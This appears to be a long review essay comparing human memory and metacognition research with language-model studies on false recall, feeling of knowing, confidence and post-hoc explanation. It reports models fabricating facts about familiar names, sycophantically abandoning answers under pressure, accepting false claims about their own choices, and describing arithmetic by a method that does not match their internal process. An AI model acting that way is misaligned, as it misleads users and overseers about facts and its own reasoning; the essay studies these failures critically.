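Together, the experiments suggest that the false memory comes from judging by overall similarity, and that an exact record can override it. The embedding program, which has only positions in a space, and the recurrent state, which is only a summary, both accept the lure. A model that also keeps a separate entry for each word usually rejects it.

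Attention is an imperfect record, however, because it also works by similarity. Cao and colleagues explain that it compares a query with every stored entry and returns a blend that favours the closest matches. On a short list, "sleep" has no exact match, and the separate entries are enough to establish that it was absent. Among 980 statements built from the same few objects and locations, a false pair partly matches many entries, which may be why GPT-4.1 accepted so many false pairs.

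### A list in the prompt and a fact in the weights

The list test measures memory for something in the prompt, but most fabrication arises when the answer has to come from the weights. If similarity causes errors when a model has no exact record to check, those errors should appear in references the model invents without a search tool. Many of the invented references Naser examined were corrupted versions of real titles, which looks a little like combining "sunflower" and "moonlight" into "sunlight". The resemblance is only in the output, though, and none of the list experiments tests whether the two kinds of error have the same cause.

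*The Price of Meaning* comes closest to testing this. Ray Barman and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B factual questions from the PopQA dataset, with no documents to consult, and counted how many sentences in a sample of Wikipedia were similar to each question. The model answered 100% of questions correctly when fewer than 50 sentences were similar and 11.3% when more than 1,000 were. They conclude that similar facts interfere with each other in the model's weights.

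This is weak evidence, because questions with many near neighbours may differ in other ways, such as belonging to harder types. The perfect score is also suspicious for such a small model, and it may come from a few easy questions. A better experiment would train models on the same facts while varying how many similar facts appear in the training data.

If the account is right, the remedy is to give the model the exact text, as search tools do. But many search tools choose the text by comparing embeddings, so the same error can occur during the search. A search for one drug may return a passage about a closely related one, and the model will then give the wrong answer even if it reads the passage perfectly.

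Searching by exact words avoids the problem. In *The Price of Meaning*, a keyword method accepted no lures. Ray Barman and colleagues argue that it achieved this only by becoming far less useful, because it agreed with an embedding search on only 15.5% of queries. But low agreement is evidence of this only if the embedding search was right. Their stronger argument is that an exact-word search will miss a passage that makes the same point in different words, which is a reason to combine the two methods.

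### What it offers as a theory of human memory

Ray Barman and colleagues say their results "are not an analogy". In their view, brains and embedding programs make the same errors for the same reason, and false memory is a drawback of organising information by meaning. Earlier psychologists had already argued that false memories are by-products of a useful system. The embedding program adds a demonstration that very little machinery is needed to produce them. It accepts the lure even though it has no brain, no wish to please the experimenter and no train of thought in which "sleep" could come up.

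But any success of the program supports the two psychological explanations equally. Spreading association adds up the activation a word receives from each studied word, while gist memory compares the word with the overall meaning of the list. If we represent activation by similarity and gist by the average of the studied words, these are the same calculation, because the sum of a word's similarities to the studied words is proportional to its similarity to their average.

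Hybrid models fit the gist account a little better, since it has two traces, one for exact words and one for meaning. Afendulev and colleagues draw a similar parallel with explicit and implicit memory. The parallel would be more convincing if the two parts of a hybrid model responded to changes in the task, such as longer lists or a delay before the test, as the human traces do.

People can reason, but they don't check the list as a model seems to. Ray Barman and colleagues argue in *The Price of Meaning* that this is because people have no exact record outside their own memory, so by the time someone asks whether "sleep" was on the list, the word already seems like one they studied. They also say that checking takes effort and that people don't do it automatically. This explanation is plausible and fits the view that the verbatim trace is often too weak to help, but they offer no experiments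 with people to support it.

Their wider theory also covers forgetting. People's recall falls roughly in proportion to *t*^−*b*, where *t* is the time since learning and *b* is about 0.5, so quadrupling the delay roughly halves recall. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, an embedding memory with no competing items gave a *b* of only 0.009, while adding 10,000 competing sentences raised it to 0.460. The researchers see this as evidence that competition causes forgetting more than time does. But they also say that the match with human recall depends on settings they tuned, which weakens the support for their theory.

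The effect of competition depended heavily on the number of dimensions. In a related simulation, the largest *b* was 0.161 with 64 dimensions, 0.020 with 128 and 0.003 with 256. Ray Barman and colleagues cite estimates of 100 to 500 effective dimensions for brain activity, and by their own figures a memory in most of that range would hardly forget anything. *The Price of Meaning* argues that the relevant number is how many directions memories vary in within a small neighbourhood, about 10 to 15 for the embedding models, and that the brain estimates come from the visual cortex, not from areas that specialise in memory. Nobody has yet shown that memory areas have the low number the theory needs.

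The word lists allow a more direct test. If geometry explains the human error, the lists that fool the most people should have the lures closest to the studied words. Stadler and colleagues found that lists differ greatly in how many people they fool, but the four lure similarities printed in *The Geometry of Forgetting* all fall between 0.819 and 0.835. Ray Barman and colleagues compare their program with people only on the overall rate. Comparing the two list by list would need no new data from participants, and a convenient choice of threshold would be much less likely to produce a match.

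## Believing one knows the answer

People can feel sure that they know something they can't bring to mind, such as the name of an actor whose face they can picture. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. It helps people decide whether to keep searching their memory, look the answer up or admit ignorance. A language model that can't distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't will either invent answers or decline questions it could have answered. Researchers have found signals inside models that affect which of these happens.

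### Measuring a feeling about a missing answer

Hart (1965) reported the first experiments on the feeling of knowing in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. People try to answer general-knowledge questions. When they fail, they predict whether they would recognise the answer, and then they take a multiple-choice test. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) give the example "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?", with Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as the options. The feeling is accurate if people choose correctly more often when they predicted they would recognise the answer than when they predicted they wouldn't. It was fairly accurate in Hart's two experiments, which had 22 and 16 participants.

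Hart thought that memory includes a monitor that detects whether an answer is stored, even when the search for it fails. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares this monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which lists the files without opening them. Koriat argues that people have no such directory and must infer from clues whether they know something. One clue is how familiar the question seems, and another is how much comes to mind during the search.

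### Familiar questions

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, gave people arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27 and repeated some of them many times, so that they gradually learnt the answers. Each time a problem appeared, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. They then had 20 seconds if they chose to calculate, but only 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose to retrieve, which is too short to work out the answer. A correct retrieval earned a much larger reward, and people usually chose well.

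Reder and Ritter then took some familiar problems and switched multiplication to addition, or the reverse. People had seen the numbers before but didn't know the new answer, yet they were just as likely to choose retrieval as for the original problem. How often they had seen the parts of a problem predicted their choices better than whether they knew its answer.

Another possible explanation is that people mistook the altered problem for the original and began to recall the original's answer. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997) tested this in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*. They showed 25 participants certain problems repeatedly but usually cleared the screen as soon as participants had made their choice, which gave them little chance to learn the answers. The choices still depended on how familiar the problem was, not on whether people could retrieve an answer.

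Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found a similar separation with pairs of words. When people had to produce the second word of a pair instead of reading it, they recalled it better later, but their feeling of knowing didn't change. When they had seen the first word in an earlier task, their feeling of knowing rose but their recall didn't. Seeing the answer can also affect the feeling, however. In a further experiment with general-knowledge questions, people's feeling of knowing rose when they were shown either the question or the answer after trying to recall the answer.

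The judgement is also very quick. *Knowing we know before we know* (Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber, 2009) repeated the arithmetic task while recording brain activity. The brain's response to problems whose answers people went on to retrieve successfully differed from its response to problems they chose to calculate, starting between 180 and 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared.

### Fragments of an answer

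Koriat's experiment removed the question's familiarity by using meaningless strings of letters. In each of 40 trials, 30 students saw four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second, then named the colours of printed words for 18 seconds. They reported as many of the letters as they could, in any order, and earned nothing for a trial if any letter was wrong. They then estimated their chance of recognising the string, from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it out from eight strings.

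| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average estimate | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

The more letters people reported, the surer they felt, even if the extra letters were wrong. Koriat compared trials with the same number of right letters but different numbers of wrong ones. In 19 of 20 comparisons, people felt surer when they reported more wrong letters, although in 15 of 19 they did worse at recognising the string. On two trials, students reported all four letters of the previous string, and their average estimate was 90%.

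This explains how a feeling can be useful without direct access to the truth. Of the letters people reported, 88.8% were right, so the amount that came to mind was usually a good guide. It is a poor guide when a question brings mostly wrong material to mind. Koriat likens his account to Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, a later paper on his model, extends the result to general knowledge. People felt surer about questions that tended to bring some answer to mind, regardless of whether they could recognise the right one.

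Reder's participants judged before searching their memory, while Koriat's judged afterwards. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) combines the two accounts. In its model, familiarity acts early, and the amount that comes to mind matters later, but only if the question was familiar enough to start a search.

### Names a model recognises

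A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked in these numbers for a sign that a model recognises a name. They tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

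They searched the model's internal state with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks that state into many simpler components, only a few of which are active at once. One component was active for known names such as "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another for unknown names such as "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and "20 Angry Men". Both did so for all four kinds of name. The components that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

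A component that is active when a model declines to answer may not be causing the refusal, so Ferrando and colleagues changed the components directly. They asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" component, the model declined almost all of them. When they altered the weights so the model could no longer produce this component, it declined far fewer than usual. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. For comparison, they also strengthened ten components picked at random.

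These experiments are good evidence that the components affect refusals, but the changes were drastic, about twice the size of the model's whole internal state at that point. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the "unknown" component weakened the attention that normally fetches facts about a name. This is a little like a person not recognising a question and so not searching for the answer.

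The researchers found these components in Gemma before it was trained as an assistant, yet the same components controlled refusals in the assistant. Post-training probably taught the model to use this existing signal of recognition to decide whether to answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced more of this process in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outside the chat format, the model completed a sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unknown name, with pickleball. Asked the same thing in a chat, it replied that it had no record of him. The process in a chat appears to work like this:

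1. The chat format itself activates features, or recognisable patterns of internal activity, that favour declining to answer. Declining is therefore the default.
2. An unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin activates further features that reinforce the default.
3. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the features that favour declining. The model then answers "basketball".

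The researchers tested this by switching features on and off. When they switched on the "known" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes expressed uncertainty. But strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The three steps are probably only part of the process.

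### When only the name is familiar

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. The Anthropic researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when they asked about a less famous researcher. Some of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined for him too. This is one example, but it shows how a model can fabricate an answer when it recognises the name but lacks the fact.

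The error closely resembles the one in Reder and Ritter's experiment. People who had seen the numbers 23 and 27 many times thought they knew an answer they had never learnt, and Haiku answered a question about Karpathy because it recognised his name. In both cases, familiarity with the terms of the question was mistaken for knowledge of the answer. This may also help explain why models invent references so readily, since a request for a paper on a well-known subject may contain only familiar terms.

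Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, looked for signs of familiarity in twelve models, using the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities and 240 invented names. Brzezinka trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer. The classifier could separate real names from invented ones in all four families of models. In the two families trained heavily on Polish, the signal also rose with the name's popularity on Wikipedia.

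But having the signal didn't guarantee that a model would act on it. Qwen3-14B had it and still answered confidently about obscure names. Even for the most popular tenth of names, only 16% of its answers were right. Gemma-4-12B was the only model that declined questions without intervention. When Brzezinka pushed Gemma's internal state towards unfamiliarity, its refusal rate for well-known names rose from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards familiarity cut the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero.

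Brzezinka concludes that familiarity is separate from the policy that turns it into a refusal. If so, a model could hallucinate because it mistakes a familiar name for a known fact, or because it has learnt to answer whether or not the name is familiar. Training that rewards guessing might teach it to do the latter. Better recognition would help mainly with the first problem.

Brzezinka also found that methods that used the model's answer predicted errors better, on average, than methods that used only the question. From Koriat and Levy-Sadot's model, we would expect something similar in people, who have more information to judge by once they have started searching for an answer.

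### Learning a fact without learning that one knows it

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built on Koriat's work. They asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and computed a score from the probabilities of the replies "yes" and "no", P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Fu and colleagues looked for where this judgement arises by scrambling the model's representation of a question's subject and then restoring the original internal state one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through the stack recovered the judgement most. Earlier researchers using the same method had placed the recall of facts about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues infer that the judgement is a separate step from recall.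 This is reasonable, but they compare their result with one from another study, so differences between the models could account for some of the gap.

They then taught seven models new facts and checked whether the models' judgement of their own knowledge reflected what they had learned. They measured this judgement as the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

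| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after learning facts | Self-judgement before | Self-judgement after learning facts | Self-judgement after further training in judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
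| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but six became worse at judging their own knowledge. Most of these declines were small, however, and the two smallest models could hardly judge their own knowledge to begin with. Only Qwen2.5-3B lost nearly all of this ability.

A further experiment produced a larger decline. After ordinary training on 5,000 trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B's self-judgement on other trivia questions fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Its accuracy on those questions also fell, from 67% to 55%, so the training may simply have damaged the model. Fu and colleagues therefore tried a gentler method that corrected only the wrong part of the model's own answers. Accuracy on the other questions held steady at 68%, but self-judgement still fell to 0.60. Separate training in judging, given at successive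 stages of the model's learning, raised self-judgement to 0.77, and a final round of training raised it to 0.81. An existing method did at least as well on the original model, before it had learnt anything new. The new training is useful because it keeps self-judgement from falling behind as the facts change.

Koriat's account predicts nearly the opposite for people. If the feeling of knowing comes from the attempt to remember, learning material more thoroughly should bring more correct fragments to mind and make the feeling more accurate, with no separate training. Apparently, the models' judgement depends on a link between their internal state and their answers, and new learning can break that link.

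Fu and colleagues also tried to reproduce Koriat's main effect. They let Qwen2.5-7B write out its reasoning on mathematics problems, stopped it at different points and asked whether it could solve the problem. As the reasoning grew longer, the scores moved closer to 1 for problems where the model ended with "yes" and closer to 0 where it ended with "no". The model's judgement became more definite, but we can't tell whether it became more accurate, because they compared the scores with the model's own final verdict and not with whether it solved the problem. The result also isn't Koriat's effect, in which more material made people surer even when the material was wrong. To test for that, they would need to add wrong steps to the reasoning while keeping the number of right ones the same.

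Fu and colleagues write that their training objective "does not instantiate or validate" the human cognitive process.

### People and models rating the same answers

A feeling of knowing concerns an answer one hasn't yet recalled. Most studies comparing people with models instead measure confidence in an answer already given. That confidence can be judged on calibration, which is how closely it matches accuracy, and on sensitivity, which is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, because their confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

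Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, cite work by Cash and colleagues in which people and models did the same tasks. Both tended to be overconfident, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. By contrast, *Generative AI as a metacognitive agent*, a 2024 comparison on an exam in professional coaching skills, found models less prone than people to overconfidence on difficult questions. The models also differed greatly from one another. Llama 3 and Mistral Large were underconfident, while Claude 3 Opus was highly overconfident. A single comparison of people with models is therefore a poor guide to any particular model.

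How well calibrated a model appears also depends on how researchers obtain its confidence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, models have given well-calibrated scores on various multiple-choice questions but are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words. Steyvers and Peters report that the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers separate right from wrong better than the confidence it states. Some of the model's information about likely errors therefore doesn't reach the user. One possible reason is that the people whose preferences guide post-training tend to give lower ratings to answers that express doubt.

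People can become better calibrated through feedback and by reflecting on their reasoning, as Steyvers and Peters note, but this doesn't always happen quickly. Paynter and colleagues told participants after every problem whether they had been right. The share of attempted retrievals that succeeded was 27%, 20%, 36% and 45% in successive quarters of the session, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. The analysis included only 19 people, so it could have missed a real improvement.

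Models can also improve, for example through training that rewards them for accurately conveying their uncertainty to a listener. But within a conversation, a model can adjust after a run of mistakes only by using the record of those mistakes in its prompt. If it expresses more doubt as the conversation goes on, that doesn't prove it has adjusted to its mistakes, because a model may back down from a correct answer when a user criticises it.

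In 2012, Koriat proposed that people feel sure of an answer when the candidates that come to mind agree with one another. Semantic entropy relies on the same idea. Steyvers and Peters point out that psychologists and computer scientists developed the two independently, so psychology did not supply this remedy. The parallel is also limited, because Koriat's theory describes something that happens inside a person, while outside software calculates semantic entropy from several separate answers.

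### The same cue, perhaps not the same mechanism

The human feeling of knowing and the models' internal signals clearly have similar functions. Both help determine whether an answer is given, and both predict accuracy better than chance, though neither is fully reliable. Similar conditions probably cause errors in both. People and models are both prone to answer when the terms of a question are familiar but the answer is missing.

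The evidence for a shared mechanism is much weaker. In Haiku, recognising a name switches off a default refusal that the chat format switches on, and nothing in the human experiments points to such a default. People's rapid judgement comes before they retrieve the answer, whereas Fu and colleagues located the models' judgement in later layers than factual recall. This doesn't support the idea that the processes match, though the order of layers isn't equivalent to the stages of a person's memory search. People and models also differ in how new learning affects their self-judgement, and this difference matters most in practice because developers update their models often.

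The experiments with people and models also manipulated different things. Schunn and colleagues made a problem familiar by showing it repeatedly, while Ferrando and colleagues and the Anthropic researchers changed a model's internal activity directly. A closer match to the human experiment would be to train a model on text that mentions invented people hundreds of times but never gives certain facts about them, such as their birthplaces, and then ask where they were born. If the model began to invent birthplaces for these people but still declined to answer about names it had never seen, that would show that familiarity alone can mislead a model, as it misled the people doing arithmetic.

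## Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

Healthy people can sincerely give false accounts of themselves, as patients with brain damage do, and one such case is when someone asks them to explain a choice. Unlike the feeling of knowing, which comes before an answer, these explanations come afterwards, and people seldom have trouble finding one. Language models also explain their choices fluently, and in 2026 one researcher ran the same kind of test on people and models.

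### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a supposed consumer survey that asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The four pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. The researchers found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

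In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Those who had learnt that pair were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

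People can also get cause and effect the wrong way round. Students watched an interview with a teacher with a foreign accent who acted either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked the teacher and found the accent irritating. They insisted that the accent had made them dislike the teacher, although only the teacher's manner differed between the two versions.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by applying a general theory about what usually influences a choice of that kind, without consulting any memory of how they decided. This would explain why people are sometimes right, since the usual cause is often the real one. The best evidence for the proposal is that observers who only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported, including the wrong ones. If an outsider can give the same explanation,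 the participant doesn't need special access to their own mind to give it.

### Knowing one's thoughts but not their causes

A shopper who said that the right-most pair of stockings seemed better made may have been reporting a real impression. That impression may have come from the position of the stockings without the shopper knowing it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace this distinction to the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. They separated reporting what one is thinking about during a task from explaining why one did something, which takes further inference. A later review of 94 studies supports the distinction. On average, thinking aloud had no detectable effect on accuracy, while having to describe or explain one's thinking was associated with changes in performance.

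*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a similar objection to the stocking experiment. It argues that the experiment tested whether people knew the causes of their decision process, and that researchers mistook this for a test of whether people could observe the process itself.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Also, when a cue raises a response from 10% to 20%, about half of those responses would have occurred without it, so a student who said she named Tide because of her mother's shopping habits may have been right. In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that a difference between groups can't establish what any one person knew. To answer that objection, an experimenter needs to know what each individual chose.

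### A card trick with photographs

*Choice blindness*, Petter Johansson's doctoral thesis, reprints a 2005 paper by Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

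People noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including people who later claimed to have noticed something raised the figure to 26% at most. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". People did no better when the two faces were less alike. Unlimited time to choose helped a little, but even then, with the less similar faces, they noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time.

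People explained their supposed choice of a swapped face with as much detail, emotion and confidence as they explained their real choices. About 13% of the explanations for swapped faces mentioned something that only the swapped face had. One man said he liked earrings, which the woman he had chosen was not wearing. But about 11% could only have been about the original choice, as when a woman holding a picture of a solemn face said she had picked it for the smile. Some people evidently retained part of their real reason without noticing that it didn't fit the new face.

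A swap can also change what people later believe they prefer. In a computer version of the experiment, 20 students took a surprise memory test. They correctly identified the face they had originally chosen in 92% of the ordinary pairs, but in only 33% of the pairs where they had missed a swap.

### Did they really not notice?

Someone who notices a swap may have reasons to keep quiet about it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues ran two computer experiments to find out how often people notice a swap but say nothing (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 2025). They swapped eight of 30 choices, showed each swapped picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation, and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked people to point out the swapped pictures.

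| Experiment | People | Swaps reported at the time | Swaps reported then or afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | 120 | 13% | 26% at most |
| Grassi and colleagues, colour photographs | 41 | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces | 23 | 60% | 72% |

In the experiment with colour photographs, people's pupils widened even at swaps they did not mention. Ten people never objected, and nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people mostly detect the swap but hesitate to report it.

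This is convincing for the photographs and less so for the faces. In the second experiment, people identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported at the time. Picking out a swap after learning about the trick also doesn't prove that someone noticed it earlier, because they could pick it out just by remembering their original choice. And eight swaps give people more chances to become suspicious than three. Only ten of the 41 people in the first experiment reported the first swap they saw. The original figure of 13% probably understates how much people notice, but some of the blindness seems real.

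Of the ten people who stayed silent, eight said they had made up reasons for pictures they had not chosen. If they knew about the swaps, they were going along with the experimenter rather than confabulating in the clinical sense, because they did not believe what they were saying. That failing has its own counterpart in language models.

### The same trick with chatbot answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to a task people do when they help train a model. Fifty online participants each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better answer in each pair. For ten of the pairs, a second page then showed the chosen answer and asked the participant to justify the choice. In four of those ten, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

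The 50 participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four of their swaps. One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer itself a planet, for giving "specific and accurate information".

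Here too, some participants may have noticed the swaps without saying so. Nine people who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. Many participants may also have had only weak preferences. Their choices agreed with the existing labels for these pairs 56.1% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Accepting the other answer is a smaller lapse for someone who could hardly choose between the two.

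In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people would like them. Wu trained reward models on data with some labels reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice. But the average gap between its scores for good and bad answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and a larger model's gap halved at about 33%. Errors in the pairs of answers that were hardest to tell apart did the most damage.

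That is a useful warning about mislabelled data, but choice blindness does not cause mislabelling. Wu's software recorded each original choice before making the swap, and ordinary rating work involves no swap. The human experiment shows, more narrowly, that asking raters to justify their choices is a poor way to check that the recorded choices are the ones they made.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

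Wu then tested 15 language models on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose one answer from each pair and gave its reasons. The next message stated matter-of-factly that the model had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%.

When a model did accept a choice it had not made, its response could look very human. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first rejected one answer as unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred that answer, it praised the same text as focused and clear, and criticized the one it had originally chosen.

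People and models faced different tasks, so the low rates do not mean that most models know their own preferences better than people do. A person holding the wrong photograph can check it only against a memory of the choice. A model's first answer is still in the prompt, along with its reasons, so the model can reject the false claim just by comparing two pieces of text. The experimenter also gave people a real photograph or a real answer to look at, while the models received only an assertion that contradicted the text in their prompt.

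To test how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu had them give only a letter in the first round. Acceptance of the false attribution rose significantly in only four of the 15 models. Wu summarizes the effect of removing the reasons as a surge to over 50%, but that describes only DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly every false attribution, and one became less likely to accept. Even in this version, the model's original letter stayed in the prompt. To match the card trick, the experimenter would have to replace that letter with the opposite choice.

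Another condition left the record of the model's choice intact and applied pressure. The message correctly stated the model's choice, then said, without giving reasons, that the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. Wu excluded the other two because a coding error had mixed the false attribution into the pressure. Models that had reliably corrected a false statement about their choice abandoned that choice as soon as someone disagreed with it. Loss of the record can't explain this, so it looks like sycophancy.

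Giving way was less clearly a mistake. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is partly a matter of taste, and a user who asks an assistant to reconsider may reasonably expect it to. Wu did not put the human participants under the same pressure, so there is no human figure to compare with the 91.4%. The closest human counterpart may be the people in the pupil experiment who noticed the wrong picture and explained it anyway.

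All 15 models date from 2024 and 2025, and none was among the strongest available by late 2026.

### Sticking to an answer because it is one's own

Models do not always give way so easily. People show a choice-supportive bias, coming to think better of an option because they chose it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) looked for the same bias in models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B.

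Researchers asked a model to pick the correct latitude of a city from two options. A second message then gave the answer and stated accuracy of another, fictitious model. That answer agreed with the first model's, disagreed with it or was blank. The first model then gave a final answer. In half the conditions, it could see its original answer. In the other half, the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". They could not erase a person's memory of a choice this way.

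The model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, with rates of 33.2% when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Seeing an answer made the model more likely to keep it only when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own.

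Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the model was simply copying. They asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers. This is the closest of these experiments to the card trick, and the model usually rejected the swap. But the model could work out the right answer again from the question, whereas someone choosing between two faces has no right answer to work out.

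Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence that the human bias, too, attaches to one's own choices and not to other people's. In the computer version of the photograph experiment, people who missed a swap later tended to remember the swapped face as the one they had preferred. Their memory followed the choice they believed they had made. One explanation for the human bias is that sticking to a decision saves the effort of keeping every possibility in mind. A model has no such effort to save when the question is still in its prompt. It may have learnt to be consistent from text in which speakers usually stand by what they have said, but the experiments did not test this.

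When the other model disagreed, the bias had to compete with an opposite one. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as the rule allows. In this example, that would take it from 80% to about 36%, and the model would switch. Advice that agreed with the model moved it only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Even an adviser described as right half the time, which is no better than a coin, usually changed the model's mind unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

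Unlike people, who are prone to confirmation bias and give more weight to information that supports their choice, Gemma gave more weight to information against its choice. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential. They add that sycophancy alone does not explain the results, because a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to advice that agrees with it, and should not be more likely to keep an answer just because that answer is visible. They could not rule out confirmation bias when the first answer was visible, because the model's confidence was then already close to its maximum.

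### How a model explains its arithmetic

In these experiments, the researchers knew what the model had chosen. An explanation of how it reached an answer is harder to check, because someone has to find out what happened inside the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two parallel routes. One estimated the total while the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

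The model presumably learnt to add because that helped it predict text containing sums, and separately learnt to explain addition from explanations people had written. Nothing in ordinary training requires its explanation to match how it adds. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices with a general theory of how such choices come about. In both cases, the explanation may still be right by luck.

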